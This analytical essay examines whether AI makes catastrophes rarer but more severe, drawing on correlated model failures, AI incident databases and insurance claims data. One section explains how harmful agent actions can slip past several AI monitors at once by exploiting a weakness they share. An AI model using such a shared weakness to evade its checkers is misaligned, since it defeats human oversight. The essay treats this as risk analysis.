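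A backup helps less if it has the same fault as the system it replaces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even separately developed models may have the same vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, finds that using models from more providers does not remove the main cause of correlated failures. When the agents faced misleading information, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a baseline with only random noise. The paper acknowledges that features of real markets, such as traders who adapt, could make the effect larger or smaller.

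Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about everyone using one algorithm. They mainly discuss hiring. If all employers rank candidates with the same algorithm, a person whom one employer rejects may still be the next employer's first choice. The number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs, which the algorithm does not change. This argument doesn't carry over to catastrophic failures, because nothing similar limits how many firms can fail at once. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can make problems easier to find and correct, and that may well be true of faults in AI models.

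### Safeguards that miss the rare large event

Safeguards can share faults too. Suppose three AI systems check everything an agent does, and each misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that one harmful action in 100 exploits a weakness that all three systems share. About 11 in 1,000 then get through, ten of them by exploiting the shared weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that when several agents make the same mistake, their agreement makes the result look reliable.

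An input that fools all the checkers may also fool other systems built on the same model, so the failures the checkers miss could be the ones most able to spread.

Safeguards that stop only small events may indirectly make large ones more common by encouraging people to take more risk. In the invented record, 1.98 events a year kill up to 100,000 people and 0.02 kill more. If new safeguards halve the number of smaller events, and this reassures people enough that they use the technology twice as much, there are again 1.98 smaller events a year, but the larger ones double to 0.04. The total rises only from 2 to 2.02.

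Better information can also remove small disturbances while making large ones worse. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a financial crisis, more precise information doesn't change the probability of a crisis, but it causes more investors to join the run when a crisis happens.

In a simplified model of a bank run, for example, a bank fails if the share of depositors who withdraw their money exceeds its strength, a number between 0 and 1. Each depositor's only information is an estimate of the bank's strength with some random error, and they withdraw if failure seems more likely than not. In equilibrium, the bank fails whenever its strength is below 0.5, however large the errors are.

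| Bank's strength | Outcome | Share who withdraw, typical error of 0.2 | Share who withdraw, typical error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Survives | 31% | Almost none |
| 0.4 | Fails | 69% | Almost all |

With more precise information, banks fail exactly as often as before, but partial runs on sound banks disappear and runs on weak banks become total. Until the next failure, the banking system would look calmer to an observer.

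The result assumes that nobody intervenes. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe, but that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effective the authorities are.

### Attacks that once needed experts

Someone who wants to kill many people may lack the skill, so the attack fails or stays small. If AI provided the missing skill, the same number of attackers could cause a few much larger events. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that one motivated person with AI could do what previously took teams of experts and significant resources.

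*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

That is a fivefold increase, but it would barely change the count of catastrophes. It would add 0.012 events a year to the two a year in the invented record, an increase of 0.6 percent. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in 20 years would fall only from 94 to 74 percent.

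*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers attackers who act alone. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The paper equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

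Both sets of numbers depend heavily on judgment, and both apply only if AI has certain abilities and attackers use them. If AI persuaded more people to attempt attacks, small and failed attacks would become more common too, and the count would rise.

AI already has some of the relevant skill in computer security. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could fix their systems. A new model can therefore increase the risk to many organizations at once, even if the model itself isn't faulty.

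### Events that outrun the response

Some events, such as epidemics and computer worms, keep growing until someone stops them. Suppose an event starts with m deaths and grows at a constant rate g, so that it has killed m × e^(gt) people after t days. Suppose also that responders have the same chance r of stopping it each day, so the probability that it lasts longer than t days is about e^(−rt). The event exceeds x deaths if it lasts longer than ln(x/m)/g days, so

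P(severity exceeds x) = e^(−r ln(x/m)/g) = (x/m)^(−r/g).

This is a power law with tail exponent α = r/g, the speed of the response divided by the speed of growth. If events grow 25 percent faster and the response does not improve, α falls from 1 to 0.8, the same change in shape as in the earlier examples, but the same number of events begin.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be least reliable when people need it most. They also expect it to speed up financial crises, so that a crisis that once took days to unfold might take minutes. Officials who must meet before they act may then have no chance to limit the damage.

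Researchers could eventually detect the fall in α from moderate events if AI sped up every event, but probably not if it sped up only a few, as in the mixture example.

### Could the number of events rise first?

AI may make small events more common before it affects large ones. Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, quotes William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers. Ransomware attacks used to need a team, and the cost of paying that team limited how many attacks were worthwhile. Altman argues that if AI agents do most of the work, criminals can also attack small firms that were not worth the effort before. He calls this an early signal and "not yet a trend of losses".

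The objection that AI will also make events more frequent is convincing for crimes that become cheaper to commit. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that fraud claims at the insurer Travelers have risen in both frequency and severity. AI may therefore change the number of events as well as the harm each one does.

But a rising count would also be a poor guide to the largest events. Most attacks on small firms would cause too little damage to enter a record of catastrophes. In a record with a lower threshold, these attacks would increase the share of small events, so the tail would look lighter even if the largest attacks had become more likely.

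Altman's colleague Richard Ford emphasizes the opposite effect in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (2026). He sees the main change in accumulation, the insurers' term for one cause producing losses for many policyholders at once. Altman and Ford could both be right, since cheap attacks could make losses more frequent while shared software makes the worst ones larger.

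### Could AI make catastrophes less severe?

AI could also help people notice problems sooner and repair them faster. In the growth model, a faster response raises α. If AI doubled the speed of every response and left growth unchanged, α would rise from 1 to 2, and million-death events would go from one every 500 years to one every 500,000 years.

Anesthesia accidents became less severe as people learned from past failures. Trout and colleagues describe a program in which insurers and anesthesiologists in the United States studied malpractice claims to find safer practices. Deaths under anesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent. But anesthesiologists had many separate accidents to learn from, and people would not have that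 many very large AI failures to study.

The benefit also depends on whether the faster response works in the worst cases. Suppose AI raises α to 2 for 99 percent of events, while the other 1 percent come from the second distribution in the mixture example.

| Deaths exceeded | Original record | Faster response to 99% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 years | 25 years |
| 100,000 | 50 years | 50 years |
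| 1,000,000 | 500 years | 158 years |

Events above 10,000 deaths become a fifth as frequent, so the record would show a large improvement for decades, even though million-death events become about three times as frequent. If the faster response also worked on the rare events, the improvement would be real at every size. Nobody could tell from the record which case was true until several very large events had occurred.

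### Can a change exist that no record would reveal?

The mixture example might make the argument seem impossible to refute with any record, since a steady count, a falling count and 20 years without a very large event would all be compatible with a greater risk.

This objection is correct about the strong version of the argument, because the data's inability to reveal a change is not evidence that the change happened. The same data are also compatible with a lower risk. If AI had eliminated every event above 100,000 deaths, there would be none in twenty years, but there was a 67 percent chance of that even if nothing had changed. A steady count is therefore no evidence that AI has made the largest events more likely, and only very weak evidence that it has not.

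Someone who claims that AI has raised the risk needs evidence from outside the record of events. People can test the proposed mechanisms without waiting for a catastrophe. If models from different companies rarely fail on the same inputs, or if responders can stop fast-moving events in time, the case for a greater risk is weaker.

### What evidence about mechanisms can add

Tests can measure within days how often models fail together. Suppose two models from different providers are given the same 1,000 test cases, and each fails on 50. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case about 2.5 times. If they both fail on 25 cases, using the second model as a backup gives much less protection than its overall failure rate suggests. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends auditing whole populations of models this way, as well as testing each model.

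Exercises can measure how fast a response is in a similar way. A bank or hospital can simulate the failure of its AI supplier and record how long it takes to switch to a backup. Comparing that time with how quickly the damage would grow gives a rough estimate of r/g, at least for that kind of failure.

Experiments can test whether AI supplies missing expertise. Biologists disagree about how much laboratory work depends on practical skills that novices cannot learn from instructions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses forecasts of a randomized trial that tested whether AI helps novices with such work. Such a trial can show whether AI reduces one obstacle to an attack, but not how many people would attempt an attack.

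Insurers already combine such evidence when they have few losses to study. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test results to help set prices, and that insurers model possible catastrophes as they do for hurricanes. They note that insurers priced nuclear risks accurately as early as the 1970s, with very little data.

Insurance claims are unlikely to provide the missing data on AI catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that exclusions and limits on payments leave the economy largely uninsured against them. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) says there are too few past AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly losses are linked in extreme cases, and suggests using similar events instead, such as cloud outages and faulty software from shared suppliers. The outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024 is one candidate. Trout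 and colleagues put its cost in the United States at tens of billions of dollars.

An estimate built from mechanisms can still be far from the truth. To estimate the rate of very large attacks, for example, an analyst might multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that a successful attack spreads widely. If the analyst knows each of these to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result is accurate only to within a factor of about seven. That error could hide the fourfold increase in the mixture example.

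Test results also go out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so a test of this year's models may be of little use for judging next year's.

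## What do records of AI incidents and losses show so far?

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising quickly, whereas the argument about hidden severity assumes a steady total. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count by researchers at MIT, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Most were far too small to be recorded as catastrophes, but they could still be informative if AI changes the severity of events of every size.

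Use of AI has grown even faster than the number of incidents. Trout and colleagues report an index of each for 2023 to 2025. The incident index, which combines incident databases, companies' safety disclosures and lawsuits, roughly doubled each year. The usage index, which combines message counts, spending and the amount of text that models process, grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which built the indexes, sells AI insurance.

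### Autonomous vehicles: was the count really flat?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the number of AI incidents with their severity, and it seems at first to find the pattern that the argument predicts. It covers 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports. A straight line fitted to the monthly count had no significant slope (p = 0.775). Abraham and colleagues also weighted each incident by severity, and a line fitted to the monthly sum of the weights rose weakly (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact while their frequency stays stable.

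Other figures in the paper contradict the claim that the count was flat. In the fitted trend, the monthly rate rises by 0.006 incidents each month, from about 0.2 to 1.0 over 128 months. The monthly counts have a variance of 0.75, so the slope's standard error should be about 0.002 and its p-value about 0.004. Abraham and colleagues also fitted a model designed for counts, which gave a significant rise of 44 percent every 37 months (p = 0.007), almost the same slope. The value of 0.775 may belong to a different series.

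An increase in the number of incidents would raise the weighted series even if severity stayed the same. The slope of the weighted series is about 0.8 percent of its average per month, compared with about 1 percent for the count, so there is no sign that the average incident has become more severe.

The ratings are also a poor measure of harm. Abraham and colleagues chose the weights by hand, giving 1 to a negligible incident, 3 to a minor one, 10 to a substantial one and 50 to a severe one. The record has 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. The three substantial ones are a navigation incident during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Two fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, rank below all three because the ratings reflect analysts'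 views of national security impact rather than physical injury.

If both fatal crashes were rated severe, each would add almost 50 points to the first half of the record, and the weighted series would slope down (about −0.006) instead of up (+0.011).

### How well do media reports track accidents?

California has a better record of the same industry. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the media-based database month by month from January 2019. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in media coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not significant.

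In October 2023, Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the media-based measure of risk rose because journalists were writing about Cruise. Someone with only the media-based record could have concluded that the suspension increased the risk.

From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database lists 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. This rate is approximate because the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California. It fell over the four years, but not significantly (p = 0.27). With so few incidents, a comparison of the first and second halves would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the rate had changed by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

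### Language models with equal error rates

Researchers can study the severity of AI errors without waiting for incidents by grading models' mistakes in tests. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 language models whose weights anyone can download. Each answer received a grade from 0 (correct) to 4 (confidently stated fabrication). Wang then used these grades in place of earthquake magnitudes to estimate the slope b of the Gutenberg-Richter law. A smaller b means that a larger share of a model's errors are severe.

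DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586, but slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. If those slopes are taken at face value, moving two points up the scale makes errors about 20 times rarer for the first model and 175 times rarer for the second. Using human grades, Wang found that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but slopes whose 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. There were 31 such pairs when language models did the grading.

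The slopes are not fully comparable, because Wang chose a separate threshold for each model and fitted the slope only to errors above it. In the results graded by language models, the slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 covers errors from 0.5 upwards, while the slope for Ministral-14B covers only errors from 2.5 upwards. Comparing two versions of DeepSeek suggests that this difference in thresholds can matter a lot. V3.1 has a slope of 0.94, fitted from 2.5 upwards, and V3.2 has a slope of 0.60, fitted from 0.5 upwards. Their confidence intervals are far apart, yet a direct test of the two versions found no significant difference (p = 0.87).

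The threshold determines whether larger models seem better or worse. Larger models had smaller slopes with the separate thresholds (a correlation of −0.56 among models that use all their parameters for every answer), but bigger slopes with a single threshold of 1.5 (+0.84). Wang thinks both findings are real, because larger models' errors could thin out faster in the middle of the scale and more slowly at the top.

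Several checks that Wang had specified in advance failed:

- Reducing the nine grades to five almost destroyed the ranking of models by slope. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.16, and the target was more than 0.85.
- Correcting for graders who were too harsh gave a correlation of 0.847, just below the same target.
- Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and too low for 17.

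The failed prediction matters most here because estimating the risk of very large events from moderate ones requires a similar extrapolation. Errors at every level of severity were more common on the hard questions, but the slope changed little, so results on the easy questions gave no indication of the increase.

A simpler comparison supports Wang's main claim better than the slopes do. Wang counted severe errors (those graded 3 or higher) and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of severe errors. But the worst possible outcome in this test is an invented fact in an answer to a test question, and the scale stops at 4, so it can't measure how far a tail extends. The study also compares models instead of following severity over time.

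### Losses filed under other names

Insurance claims have an advantage over graded answers and media reports because they measure severity in money, but few mention AI. Hinton reports that businesses ranked AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Losses involving AI usually appear as cyber claims, product liability claims or claims against company directors. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's center for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg."

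Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* describes current losses as relatively calm. That could be accurate for confirmed AI losses, but any number of others may not have been labeled as such. Allianz is now building a system to track AI claims by cause. Once insurers adopt such labels, AI claims will appear to increase even if nothing else changes.

Allianz sorts the losses into four types, and AI's responsibility differs between them:

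- In a direct loss, an AI system causes the harm. A truck crash victim, for example, claimed that a driver-assistance system had failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.
- In a related loss, the dispute is about AI. The main examples are lawsuits over "AI washing", in which investors accuse a company of exaggerating its use of AI.
- In an accelerated loss, AI increases the scale of fraud or cyberattacks. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after a deepfake video call deceived an employee.
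- In a dependency loss, something else fails, but reliance on AI makes the failure more costly.

Losses from depending on AI fit the argument in the previous section most closely. In one case, an outage hit the supply chain platform where a large retailer used AI to forecast demand and run its warehouses, so its distribution centers had to fall back on paper, which led to wrong orders and delays. AI didn't cause the outage, so it didn't add to the number of outages, but Daum believes dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage itself did. This is one insurer's judgment about a few cases, and nobody knows how much the same outage would have cost a retailer without AI.

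A September 2026 report from the research organization RAND helps explain why claims data show so little. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes how Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' regulatory filings, lawsuits and incident databases for the report. Most insurers' policies neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly. Whether an insurer pays for such a loss can therefore depend on wording that predates the technology, and on how a dispute about that wording ends.

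Romanosky and Robinson also found that incident databases and court records cover different problems. Misinformation and deepfakes account for 84 percent of public incidents involving generative AI (599 of 713), but 60 percent of lawsuits (150 of 249) concern intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Estimates of the severity of AI incidents based on lawsuits would therefore mostly reflect the value of copyright claims.

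Cyber insurance has longer records, and one large insurer's recent figures point towards less severe losses. African Eye Report's *Allianz Commercial* (2025), a reprinted press release, says that Allianz expected about 700 cyber claims in 2025, much the same as before, while insured losses from ransomware had fallen. Allianz attributes the fall to customers detecting and stopping attacks earlier. An attack that ends in data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim contains early. If one attack in 100 costs that much and the rest are contained early, it accounts for about 91 percent of the total cost. If two did, the total would almost double with no change in the number of attacks. The average severity of claims could therefore rise or fall sharply, for reasons unrelated to AI, while the number of claims stays steady.

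| Figure | Change | What can be attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in MIT's count | From 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025 | Every incident involves AI, but use of AI and attention to it also grew |
| Securities class actions related to AI | From 7 in 2023 to 16 in 2025 | The subject of the suit, which is often what a company said about AI |
| AI-related cybercrime in the United States, from the FBI | $893 million in 2025 | Some of it, since criminals might have stolen part of the money without AI |
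| The retailer's outage | One loss larger than it might have been | Part of the severity, in Allianz's judgment, but not the outage |
| Allianz's cyber claims | Steady count and smaller ransomware losses in 2025 | Unknown, because the figures do not separate AI's effect |

None of these figures shows that AI has changed how often extreme losses occur or how large they are. Only the retailer's case is relevant to how AI affects the size of a loss it didn't cause, and that case is a single event.

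### Have the largest AI losses grown?

Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in a series of court cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. By 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful death suits that Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions each.

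The largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, as with terrorist groups and their deadliest attacks. If α = 1, the fourfold growth in the incident index between 2023 and 2025 would typically make the largest loss about four times as large.

An increase from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is much more than fourfold, but the Air Canada case was memorable and not necessarily the most expensive of its year. If the series included all AI, not only language models, it would begin with the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018. The amounts in lawsuits are also only claims, and courts may award less or nothing. The cases do show that AI systems now do work in which a mistake can be very expensive. That is a good reason to expect larger losses, but the cases don't measure how likely extreme losses are.

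### What a usable record would need

A record can show a change in the shape of the severity distribution only if it has a consistent unit of severity, a known severity above which it is complete, a measure of exposure and a fixed definition of an event. Existing AI databases meet none of these requirements.

The most basic problem is measuring severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which had 1,498 incidents in June 2026 and rates each from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. Giudici and colleagues point out that such ratings give only an order. A 4 is worse than a 3, but it could be twice as bad or a hundred times as bad, and a tail exponent can't be estimated without those ratios. The highest ratings are also rare, with only 10 incidents rated 5 for direct financial harm. Even if two of them fell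 in the earlier half of the incidents and eight in the later half, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.11). Deaths or inflation-adjusted financial losses would be better measures.

Completeness is hard to establish when the sources keep changing. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset by searching hundreds of millions of news articles in several languages. One source, a licensed collection of almost three million negative articles about AI from Chinese news, begins only in October 2023. Another covers only 2023. The number of recorded incidents could therefore jump when a source begins and drop when it ends. An analyst would have to use the same sources throughout and check them against an independent list, as Abraham and colleagues did with California's collision reports.

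Zhang and colleagues count an event only if a report identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. Incidents can therefore be included without a date, but those can't be used to detect a change over time. A computer model then groups articles that describe the same incident. Zhang and colleagues list unclear boundaries between incidents as a persistent problem of such databases. Faults in shared systems will make this problem worse, because they can affect many companies at once. Romanosky and Robinson describe a similar difficulty with what they call legal shock, in which a single ruling exposes many companies to lawsuits over something they had all been doing for years.

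Researchers often have to estimate exposure from rough substitutes. Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents, and estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. Between February and September 2025, incidents reached a record 13.2 a month, but relative to the programs' popularity, that was close to the long-run average. The risk per use may not have returned to normal, because nobody has measured how well popularity on GitHub tracks the making of deepfakes. Exposure data should also distinguish between uses of AI, because a changing mix of deepfakes and vehicle accidents could mislead an analyst, just as a changing mix of civil and interstate wars could.

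Having too few incidents to compare is less of an obstacle for AI than for wars or nuclear accidents. Suppose every incident in MIT's counts had a reliable loss figure, and the losses were independent and followed a power law with exponent α. Comparing the 307 incidents in 2024 with the 453 in 2025 would then have an 85 percent chance of detecting a fall in α from 1 to 0.8. But if the record were complete only above ten times the minimum loss, about 31 and 72 incidents would remain, and the chance would drop to about 18 percent. Neither comparison would cover losses on the scale of a catastrophe.

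### What reporting rules ask for

California's rules for autonomous vehicles meet more of these requirements than any of the AI databases. They define the event as a collision, make reporting compulsory and provide mileage as a measure of exposure. To record severity, Abraham and colleagues recommend an established scale such as KABCO, which runs from property damage only to death. This would stop a fatal crash from counting as minor, but it would only rank crashes by severity, without measuring how much worse one is than another.

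The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system but requires less of the information that a statistical test needs. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. This duty had not yet taken effect when Abraham and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The Act defines a serious incident by the kind of harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, rather than by its size on a numerical scale. Article 73 also does not require figures on how much people use each system, so the reports alone could not give a rate of incidents per use.

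Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend Article 73 to all types of incident, with a common classification and legal protection for companies that report near misses. The record would then include more small and moderate events, but the reporting threshold would drop partway through it. Regulators could mark which incidents would have qualified under the old rule so that analysts could still compare the two periods.

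Trout and colleagues recommend that the United States require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, under rules similar to those that already apply to cyber incidents at listed companies. They also propose an anonymous, voluntary system for other incidents, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Records from the two systems would again miss small events, because reporting them would be voluntary.

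Even a perfect reporting system would have no data from before it began. Analysts could use it to compare later periods. But to find out whether AI had already made some events more severe, they would need older records of the same kinds of events, such as outages, frauds and road accidents, measured in the same units.
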